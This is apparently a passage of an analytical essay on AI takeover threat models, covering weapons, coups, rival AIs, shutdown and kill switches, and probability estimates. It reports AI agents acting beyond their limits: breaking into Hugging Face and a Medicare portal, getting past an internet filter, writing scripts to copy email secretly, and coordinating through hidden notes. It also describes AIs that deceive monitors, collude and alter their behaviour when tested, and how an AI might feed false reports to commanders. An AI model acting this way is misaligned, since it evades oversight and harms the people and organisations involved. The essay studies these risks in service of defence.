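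Past weapons programmes suggest that design is only part of the work. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew a year after Northrop Grumman won the contract, but clearing it for operations took six more years. The THAAD missile defence system began testing in 1995, failed repeatedly and reached the field in 2008. An AI could ignore the paperwork, and better simulations would catch many faults before the first test, but it would still have to build prototypes, test them and rebuild the ones that failed.

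Some weapons programmes are fast. SpektreWorks, a firm with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the US was using it in combat less than a year later. An AI with a few tens of millions of dollars might therefore be able to run a small weapons company through human managers. It couldn't secretly build an army that way, but it could sell drones to a real army and keep some control of their software. It would then be relying on existing weapons again.

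### Nuclear weapons and disease

Many stories avoid the production problem by giving the AI a weapon that works without an army. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers couldn't rule the danger out, but they found extinction very hard to bring about.

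A nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people and still fall well short of extinction, because humans are numerous and live almost everywhere. The researchers considered a pathogen a more plausible cause of extinction. But even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to find them. In the researchers' analysis, an AI would also need to aim for extinction, have access to important physical systems, be able to deceive people and be able to survive without humans to maintain it.

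These results are less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. An AI can take over with billions of people still alive, and it might force people to comply just by threatening to use a weapon. Shulman made this point about disease in his interview with Patel. Making a pathogen also doesn't require factories as large as those described above, which is why so many scenarios end with one. AI has no proven ability to create a pathogen that could serve this purpose, and the weapons programmes that tried without AI had limited success.

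The AI's reliance on people to maintain its infrastructure is the bigger obstacle to a takeover within weeks. If a disease killed most people in a month, power stations, mines and chip factories would soon stop, and the AI would stop with them. It could try to keep some workers alive under threat, but it would have to feed them, guard them and rely on them not to sabotage anything. Otherwise, before attacking, it would need enough robots to run the economy. Even if the attack took only days, acquiring those robots would take years if their number doubled every six months to a year.

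A large nuclear exchange would destroy much of the infrastructure that an AI running in data centres depends on. Nuclear weapons are therefore more likely to matter as a threat, or because leaders ask an AI for advice in a crisis.

Researchers have used wargames to study that second case. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models each play the governments of eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models often made similar choices to the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to their instructions affected their choices. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) set three newer models against each other as the leaders of nuclear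 powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games.

The models had nothing at stake in these games and may have treated them as fiction. A model that recommends a strike in a game isn't trying to seize the weapon. The experiments are weak evidence about takeover, but useful evidence that leaders shouldn't rely on a language model in a nuclear crisis. Scharre has a related worry, that integrating AI into nuclear systems could make a crisis less stable.

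### Getting forces to stand down

An AI wouldn't have to defeat soldiers who never received an order to fight, or who received an order not to. Steckler describes two ways this could happen. The AI might threaten, extort or cajole leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, which would work only if the forces obeyed. Or it might control something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that people judged resistance too risky.

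In a coup, a small force can beat a large army that doesn't fight. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to seize a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won. An AI that could forge a president's voice, block other messages and answer officers' questions in real time would have a much better tool for this than a radio station.

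The AI might also have had years to prepare. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that an AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. Forethought is worried mainly about human plotters, but a misaligned AI could do much the same for itself if AI systems pass on orders, summarise reports and brief commanders. It wouldn't need to persuade a general to surrender if it could convince him that the failure in his data centres was a routine fault that another unit was handling.

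A false report is easier to keep up for an hour than for a week, because officers at hundreds of bases can telephone each other, look out of the window or send someone in a car. The Chinese ship incident supports both sides, since the false report put aircraft in the air, but officials checked before doing something drastic and found the mistake. A decision to do nothing may get less scrutiny than a decision to board a ship, which would help an AI that wants soldiers to stay in their barracks.

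Troops may also refuse real orders to stand down. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB took part in a coup, so the plotters had formal command of nearly all the country's armed force. The units around Moscow wouldn't storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A commander who ordered troops to let an AI take over the country would be asking at least as much of them. But the Soviet troops could see a crowd and a politician standing on a tank, while people facing an AI might not know where it was or whom to follow.

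An AI could make a more frightening threat if it controlled the nuclear arsenal, but that control would be difficult to gain. Until 2019 the US command system for nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology. Steckler cites this as an example of how slowly the military modernises. This slowness has also kept some of the most dangerous weapons in existence away from modern networks and whatever might be running on them. Governments could lose this protection if they connected newer systems to AI to make them faster.

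The AI's threats would also have to be credible. If it destroyed the country's cities, it would lose the power stations and repair crews it still needed, and a government might guess this. Its threats would become more credible as robots replaced the people it depended on. Until it had enough robots to survive alone, it would probably do better to offer leaders something they want than to threaten to kill them.

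## Resistance from rival AI systems, companies and governments

An AI that frightened a government into standing down could still lose to another AI, or to whoever owns its computers. The AI avoids this in *AI 2027* because its main rival becomes an accomplice, and in Gwern's story because the managers react too slowly. Real opponents might do better if they weren't too far behind and didn't side with the AI.

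### When a head start is decisive

Bostrom argues that whether the leading project can gain a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on the speed of takeoff. Competing projects are often a few months or years apart, so the leader may finish a two-week takeoff before anyone else starts, while several projects will go through a decade-long takeoff together.

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, but L weeks later. If capability doubles every T weeks, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival.

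| Lead | Doubling every 16 weeks | Doubling every 4 weeks | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 times as capable | 2 times | 4 times |
| 8 weeks | 1.4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 16 weeks | 2 times | 16 times | 256 times |

A lead of 16 weeks, or about four months, is worth one doubling at the slowest of these speeds and eight at the fastest. Eight doublings would make the leader 256 times as capable as its rival, but this assumes that the fastest speed has already lasted for 16 weeks. In the earlier model of an intelligence explosion with r = 2, the doublings speed up gradually. The leader completes its first two-week doubling after about twelve months. A rival four months behind then trails by roughly four doublings, which makes the leader about 18 times as capable.

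These numbers measure software quality, and the leader still has to turn that into power before the rival catches up. Finding flaws in other people's software might take days, so four months is long enough. Going from 10,000 robots to 2.5 million takes eight months if the number doubles every month, and the rival could start the same programme after four.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't give it control of the world. It never tried to use them for that purpose, so the example can't show whether a determined attempt would have succeeded. The United States still had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, which shows that a country can be ahead in a technology for years without having much of it.

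The leading companies' models were close in capability in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index and trailed it by three points on a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead on it would represent less than a month of progress.

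Open-weight models were further behind. In late September Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest score in Xiaomi's comparison of open models. In December, when recent advances threatened widely used encryption, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that the consequences could be worse if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead.

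Public scores leave out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the three that Anthropic had finished by October, so a company's lead could be longer than it appears from its products. Theft could also end that lead suddenly. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano warns that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then have no lead over a rival that might be less careful, and TheZvi summarises the result as a loss of the freedom to stop. Theft would keep one company from getting far ahead without making either company's AI safer.

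### Defenders with strong AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that *AI 2027* is inconsistent in giving its leading AIs enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. He points out that even in the scenario's "race" ending, AI is expected to cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

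Buterin's main example is the biological attack that ends the story. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. His overall range is 10–20, which he says would be enough to stop even measles.

That is true only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring this down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would die out or stop growing. After a tenfold reduction, each person would still infect between one and two others, so the disease would keep spreading.

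People would also have to install the equipment nearly everywhere. The US has almost six million commercial buildings, and if 10,000 crews each equipped one a day, the job would take about 600 days. Buterin accepts that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline, but replies that a world with the technology in *AI 2027* could install things much faster than ours. This is a fair criticism of how the story describes 2030, but humans in the story have probably lost control by the end of 2027, so the robots that could install the filters would be working for the AIs that plan the attack.

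Buterin admits that he is also more optimistic about computer security than most experts. Attackers benefit when they alone have an AI that finds software flaws, but developers who have one too can check a program for flaws before releasing it. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code for the most important systems, superintelligence must be less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. The Hugging Face attack gives his view some support, since the company used AI to help detect the intrusion and an open model to analyse it.

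To protect people from persuasion by AIs, he wants them to have a personal AI that checks what other AIs tell them, even if it is slightly less capable than those AIs. He thinks it would help a lot even if only politicians, civil servants and key programmers had one. Such an assistant might have spotted the false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, but only if it didn't share the mistakes or goals of the system that produced the report.

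Buterin acknowledges that all of this depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control all of the world's local security forces, must not be able to disable every defence at once, and must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He is unsure whether the first condition will hold, because governments might all rely on one supplier.

In his view, a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position. For example, if an AI expects to get 80% of what it wants by cooperating, and nothing if an attack fails, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. But if it expects its developer to delete it next week, even a 10% chance may look worthwhile, so the same defences may not deter it.

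### Whether rival AIs would join forces

Having several powerful AIs helps people only if some of them oppose a takeover. Many safety plans assume that one AI will police another. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman explains that this could fail if all the AIs want to take over and act at the same moment, because none would stop the others.

In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Patel asks how AIs would coordinate. Shulman answers that people can't reliably prevent them from exchanging hidden messages, though statistical patterns might reveal some of these messages. The July attack showed that agents can also coordinate openly if nobody is watching, though a few of them refused to take part.

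Those agents were mostly copies of one model and had nearly the same task, so they are good evidence about collusion within one company's swarm but weak evidence about collusion between, say, Anthropic's models and OpenAI's. The difference matters because a plot is harder to keep secret when the AIs involved decide independently. If 100 AIs each have a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is about 37% if they decide independently and 99% if they are copies that always make the same decision.

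To conspire, rival AIs would also have to trust each other. An AI might earn a guaranteed reward by reporting the plot, whereas if it joined, its partners might have no further use for it after they won. Shulman mentions that AIs may also disagree about timing, since an older one may want to act before its developer replaces it, while a newer one can wait. This disagreement could break up a conspiracy or push some AIs into an attempt that fails and alerts everyone.

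Some people go further and think the number of competitors rules out a takeover. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who writes about AI, defends this view in a debate with Liron Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. The need for funding is an obstacle for an escaped AI, but an AI inside a successful company is already funded. In another debate with Shapira, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the engineer Craig Kaplan proposes a network of many AIs that would check one another's work faster than humans can think. His plan requires the AIs to be different enough to disagree.

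Developers could increase that difference by using models from other companies as monitors and by rewarding AIs that report misconduct. But giving a competitor's AI access to their research would expose their secrets, and similar training may give the AIs similar faults. Competition between AIs seems likely to make a takeover harder, but nobody has tested whether it does when the AIs can gain much more by cooperating with each other than with people.

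### How quickly people responded in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The company was therefore unaware of it for at least six weeks, and then took between ten and forty days to tell the government.

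This was one of the slowest responses of the year. The table compares it with others, though the delays measure different things.

| What happened | When | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes | 12 May | OpenAI began the investigation that exposed the whole problem on 19 July | 68 days |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
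| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July | 2 days |
| The same break-in | 11 July | The two companies realised whose agents they were on 20 July | 9 days |
| Agents in AISI's tests acted against outsiders | 25 July | AISI ended the tests on 28 July | 3 days |
| An OpenAI agent got past an internet filter | 20 September | OpenAI had disclosed a wider pause by 25 September | 5 days |
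| An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly | Autumn | OpenAI disclosed it on 18 November | A few weeks |

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports the email case, in which the agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but isn't certain.

Most of the delay came before anyone understood what was wrong. AISI ended its tests within an hour of noticing a problem, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after it began investigating. AISI and OpenAI could act quickly because they owned the computers and could stop a test without asking anyone else, so a government would find it harder to stop somebody else's AI.

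Eighty-four days is almost three times as long as Gwern's whole story and about as long as the decisive part of *AI 2027*, but less than a tenth as long as the covert phase of *AI 2027*. Responses as slow as those of 2026 could therefore still interrupt a takeover that needed years of secret preparation, as long as somebody eventually recognised the evidence. They would be far too slow once the open phase began, though an open attack would be much easier to notice.

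The companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got past the internet filter in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and work in which they used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

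According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, within eight weeks of announcing the wider pause. It may have finished the safeguards quickly or given in to competition, and we can't tell which from the release date. The episode shows that a leading company can stop for weeks without a law forcing it to, but not that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

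Governments moved more slowly. On 29 September, 80 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is unenforceable in court. Talking to Shapira that week, the writer Robert Wright described it as companies saying they would police themselves. He also guessed that an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would come to nothing.

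Later developments were somewhat more encouraging. By early December, OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in at least some form, and Amodei had published a second essay, on what AI legislation should contain. Mowshowitz also reports that three US government bodies and eight technology companies had issued statements on recent advances in breaking encryption, urging everyone to move quickly to new methods. They issued this advice quickly, but organisations around the world will need years to replace their old encryption.

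Proposed US legislation would require companies to report incidents to a federal department within seven days, according to an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. A total of nine days is much better than 84, but a reporting deadline doesn't help in the weeks before a company knows that anything has happened.

### What switching it off would involve

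A dangerous AI may be hard to switch off, though people often say it would be simple. OpenAI more or less did it in July, but it owned the machines, knew which ones to stop and wanted to stop them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. The cost also rises steeply with the number of systems that must be shut down.

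| What people shut down | Who can do it | Main cost | Why the AI might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of agents | The developer | Lost work | Other agents carry on |
| One data centre | Its operator, perhaps under a court order | Customers lose their services | It may have backup power, or the AI may run elsewhere |
| All of one company's models | The company and its cloud providers | Lost revenue, and disruption wherever customers rely on the models | Someone else may hold a copy |
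| Large parts of the internet | Network operators in many countries | Disruption to hospitals, banks and governments | Data can take other routes, and cut-off machines still run |
| Electronics across whole regions | A nuclear power | Ruined power grids and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield the equipment inside |

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut power to even a single data centre fast enough to stop a rogue AI running there. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, modifies it for hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. The original model's developer can't switch off the modified version.

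The authorities could ask a court to order a shutdown, but that takes time, and they would first have to find the right data centre. Cutting its electricity might not stop it immediately, because data centres often hold enough generator fuel for a day or two. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their connection to the grid.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if civilisation were at stake. They are concerned with the earlier stage, when an AI is moderately dangerous and people disagree about how serious the problem is. In a fast takeover, that could be the last stage at which a shutdown would cause little disruption.

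They also warn against assuming that safeguards fail independently. If they did, four safeguards that each failed 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10,000 cases. But an AI that had deceived the people watching it might defeat all four at once, because those people would see no reason to use them.

Shutting down a whole company's AI is technically easier, but the company has to be willing. A firm with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $137 million a day, and its customers might lose much more. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies find it hard to turn off their revenue. It adds that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this claim, but they mainly affected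 training and testing, and stopping those hurts a company less than stopping a product people pay for.

OpenAI wants to automate some of these decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, it began work on "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios, with one AI monitoring the reasoning of others. This could reduce the time to act from days to seconds, but it would also cause false alarms. If the monitor checked a million agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would stop ten harmless runs a day. That is tolerable if each alarm stops one agent, but not if it shuts down the whole company. The monitor also has to be an AI that wouldn't join the AIs it monitors.

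In July 2026 members of both US parties backed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu co-introduced. According to DW, the "switch" would be a set of technical processes that a company could disable or slow down. The bill drew criticism, including in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Any central switch creates a new risk, since a hacker or a hostile AI could use it to turn off the systems that defenders rely on.

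#### A rogue AI that has spread around the world

In RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic options that the US might be able to use alone and at short notice if none of this worked. He assumes an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and that can survive without human maintainers.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the mainland US and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even within those areas, a building with metal walls and no windows could cut the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and nobody can know without trying it how much equipment would fail. The pulse could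 also wreck the power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer considers this option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage and might stop the AI's copies from coordinating. But the internet has no central switch, and its many alternative routes make a complete shutdown unlikely. People would also lose the network they use to run hospitals, move money and talk to each other about the emergency. The remaining option is to release specialised AIs to hunt the rogue one, but nobody has shown that this would work, and people might lose control of those AIs too.

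Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world, and that preventing that spread matters most. His analysis deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. A large model still needs servers full of AI chips, and Shulman notes that big server farms are easy to identify and vulnerable if AIs reveal themselves early. Shutting down an AI therefore looks feasible while it depends on a few known buildings, but close to hopeless once it can run and repair itself in thousands of places.

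#### Christiano's reasons for doubt

Christiano is more concerned about people than about cables and generators. Gibbs (2026) reports his argument in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between governments, companies and the public. If a government took drastic steps to regain control, people might not know whether AI had caused the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

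RAND's exercises also suggest that it would be hard to identify an AI as the attacker. In the one described in *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack, and about a week of game time passed before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. In the real July break-in, the companies took nine days to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents, even though the agents had made little effort to hide. A government that suspected a foreign state instead might retaliate against the wrong target while the AI carried on.

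Competition is another reason for doubt. According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the US decides further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. American leaders would then have to either continue development they consider dangerous or stop while the other country continues. Because AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, Christiano wants developers to slow down now, until they have built the means to slow down later.

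His point about confusion is strongest for shutdowns that need public support or the cooperation of many countries. It is weaker for a company switching off its own data centre, which a few people can do without persuading anyone else. Those people would be obvious targets for deception or bribery, but protecting and training them is much easier than preparing a whole population.

### Whether early incidents make people faster

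A failed or partial takeover attempt might frighten people into preparing for the next one. Shulman told Patel that if researchers could prove that an AI was planning a takeover, each government would have more reason to be careful and to believe that the others would be too. War is more likely when one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing, and clear evidence of a shared danger would reduce the risk of that mistake.

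Events in the summer of 2026 partly support his view. The pauses, the accord and OpenAI's new monitoring all followed the July attack, and OpenAI disclosed its wider pause only five days after the September incident. But disclosure hasn't become steadily faster. The email incident took a few weeks to become public, perhaps because it was less serious. China rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to an article that Shapira lists.

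People can also get used to incidents. Mowshowitz describes a rise in computer failures in November, most of which came with assurances that they were not cyberattacks. In some cases AI had overloaded a system, and in others a rushed security patch had crashed it. After a few dozen of these, staff may assume the next strange failure is harmless too. Shulman worries about a similar effect after successful safety work, because people tend to treat a risk of 1% or 0.1% as zero.

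People learn most from an incident about the kind of failure they have just seen. OpenAI now knows to monitor its hacking tests, but the next problem might appear in customer service or drug research. The AIs may also change. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that systems can already recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. If developers train away the careless misconduct they can see, they may get fewer warnings without making the AIs safer.

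Waiting for a more convincing incident before pausing is risky, because an incident large enough to convince everyone might also be too large to reverse. The headline quotation of Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", which may be right about public opinion.

To avoid a delay like the one in Gwern's story, a company can decide in advance which member of the night staff may shut down a cluster, and promise not to punish that person for a false alarm. It can then hold a drill and time the shutdown.

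## How much a scenario proves: probabilities, forecasts and method

How much a company should spend on drills like this depends on how likely a takeover is, which a story can't show. A detailed story can even mislead, because extra details make it more vivid without making it more probable.

### The conjunction objection

In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This judgment can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

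In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares *AI 2027* to the Linda problem, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. He supposes that the story needs eight independent conditions, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about one in 26 billion. He calls 5% generous but doesn't explain where it comes from, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Giving each condition a 50% chance would produce 0.4%, and 80% would produce 17%. His complaint that the *AI 2027* team should have given a probability for each step is more persuasive.

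The objection holds even with higher probabilities. Someone who gave each of the seven steps that most takeover stories share an 80% chance should still expect all seven to happen only 21% of the time. Steckler makes the same kind of argument in complaining that too many events have to happen together.

One reply is that many different sequences could end in a takeover. Shulman suggested in Patel's interview that people treat scenarios as samples, as in a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by generating many random cases and counting the results. Weather forecasters who see rain in 40 of 50 simulations put the chance of rain at about 80%, even though none of the 50 will match tomorrow's weather exactly. Any detailed story in which humans stay in control is just as improbable as a detailed takeover story, so the chance of takeover depends on the share of all possible stories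 that end in one.

Nobody can draw those stories at random, though. People who set out to write a takeover scenario will usually write one in which the AI takes over, and *AI 2027* having two endings doesn't mean that each has a 50% chance.

Morgan S borrows a method from computer security to avoid relying on a single path. An attack graph lists the intermediate goals an attacker might reach and shows which of them make others possible. Suppose an AI needs to reach three goals and has three independent ways to reach each one, all with a 30% chance of working. A story that names one way per goal has a 2.7% chance of coming true. But the AI has a 66% chance of reaching each goal by at least one of the three ways, and a 28% chance of reaching all three goals.

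This assumes that the AI can try everything and that its failures are unrelated. In practice, a failed attempt might expose the AI and end its other attempts. If the three ways to reach a goal always worked or failed together, the chance would drop back to 2.7%.

### When the steps depend on each other

The other reply is that the steps aren't independent, because a strong AI is more likely to succeed at all of them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI is strong enough to succeed at each of seven steps 95% of the time, and a 70% chance that it is weaker and succeeds at each step only 20% of the time.

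The average chance of success at each step is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20%, or 42.5%. Multiplying seven of these averages together gives about 0.25%. But the AI is either strong or weak for the whole sequence, so the correct calculation is

0.3 × 0.95⁷ + 0.7 × 0.2⁷ ≈ 21%

This is more than 80 times the other answer. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Step | Average chance, ignoring the earlier steps | Chance once all the earlier steps have succeeded |
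|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 88% |
| 4 | 42.5% | 93% |
| 5 to 7 | 42.5% each | about 95% each |

A weak AI would probably have failed by the third step, so an AI that gets that far is almost certainly strong. The statistician Nate Silver overlooked this kind of dependence in August 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. A candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably good at clearing them, so his chances at the later ones should be higher.

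All the inputs in the AI example are invented, so its 21% isn't an estimate of the real risk. The example shows that multiplying averages can give an answer that is far too low. It also shows that the chance of a strong AI matters most. If that chance were 3% instead of 30%, the answer would fall to about 2%.

Dependence doesn't raise the probability of steps that have little to do with the AI's strength, such as whether it has hostile goals. If that step had a 20% chance however strong the AI was, the total probability would fall from 21% to about 4%.

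In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoided Silver's mistake when he estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. His figures of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

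The calculation is then sound, but people can still disagree about every input. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and finds that it does not settle how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would actually win, and what would happen before anyone built it. If reasonable people can put anything from 20% to 80% on a bad answer to each question, the product of the three ranges from 0.8% to 51%. Kraus thinks it is too early to be very confident of doom or for sceptics to declare victory, and this range seems to support him.

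Kraus also points out that the obstacles in a story show where defences could help. If Sable has to steal its own weights and get into a biology laboratory, better security around either could stop it. He finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI of causing the plague. The Hugging Face attack gives his objection some support, because the company recognised within days that AI agents were responsible, though it didn't know whose they were.

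### Testing the claims

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In the same report, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepted that this is fine in casual conversation, but said laws need a chain of physical evidence.

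Soares replies that the details don't matter. He is worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with better weapons than ours, so showing that it can't hack today's nuclear arsenal doesn't reassure him. His position is consistent but nearly impossible to test. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says superintelligence will arrive unless people take deliberate steps to stop it. That forecast is also hard to test, because if superintelligence doesn't arrive, he could credit those steps.

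Khlaaf's objection is weaker against scenarios with dates and numbers. *AI 2027* describes what coding agents can do in particular months, and readers can check those descriptions against real agents. Someone who expects AIs to hide their goals can also predict how often models will deceive their testers in two years, and accept that they were wrong if the rate falls. The final step, the takeover itself, can't be checked this way, because nobody would be in a position to report the result if it succeeded. We can't infer from this that the risk is small, any more than we can for all-out nuclear war, which nobody can test either.

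#### The missing reference class

In a lecture text published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano concedes that there is no quantitative model or reference class that could show whether an AI takeover is "a 10% event or a 50% event". Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the number of similar houses that burned down last year, but he has no comparable cases for an AI takeover.

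Because AI takeover has no clear reference class, estimates of its probability depend heavily on the year we start counting from. For an event that has never happened, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next year at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of years without one. AI research became a field in 1956, and 70 years without a takeover gives 1/72, or 1.4%. But no AI of the 1960s was capable of a takeover. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four years and a chance of 1/6, or 17%. If we count from the first AI capable of a takeover, we may have no years at all, and the rule then gives 50% only because there is no data to put into it.

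Other comparisons are no more decisive, and people tend to choose the one that fits what they already think. No past technology has seized power, which suggests a low probability, but humans displaced other human species, which suggests a high one.

#### The case against p(doom)

"P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. Two writers argue in the Breakthrough Journal that debating these figures isn't making anyone smarter. They claim no special expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They recommend examining how AI could lead to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the useful remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

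The essay applies this to RAND's study of extinction. RAND's researchers doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone, partly because there aren't enough warheads, but thought an AI might secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to do it. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly commandeer industry on that scale couldn't also make more warheads. One possible answer is that governments track bomb-grade uranium and plutonium far more closely than industrial gases. It is still a good question, and nobody would have thought to ask it if RAND had given only a percentage.

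The essay is less convincing when it calls the concept of misalignment incoherent. It objects that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores an instruction not to hack, but these are different problems. An AI that helps a terrorist is being misused or lacks a safeguard, while an AI that hacks against its developer's wishes is pursuing something its developer didn't intend. The essay also notes that the high-profile incidents all involved models being tested, which limits what they show about products. However, it mainly disputes claims about extinction, and an AI could take over without causing extinction.

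### Grading the forecasts

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*. It found that progress on what it could measure had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were about on schedule. The scenario, published in April 2025, puts the committee's vote 30 months later. At 65% of that pace, the vote would come after 46 months, in early 2029. This adjustment may be out of date, because METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed during 2026.

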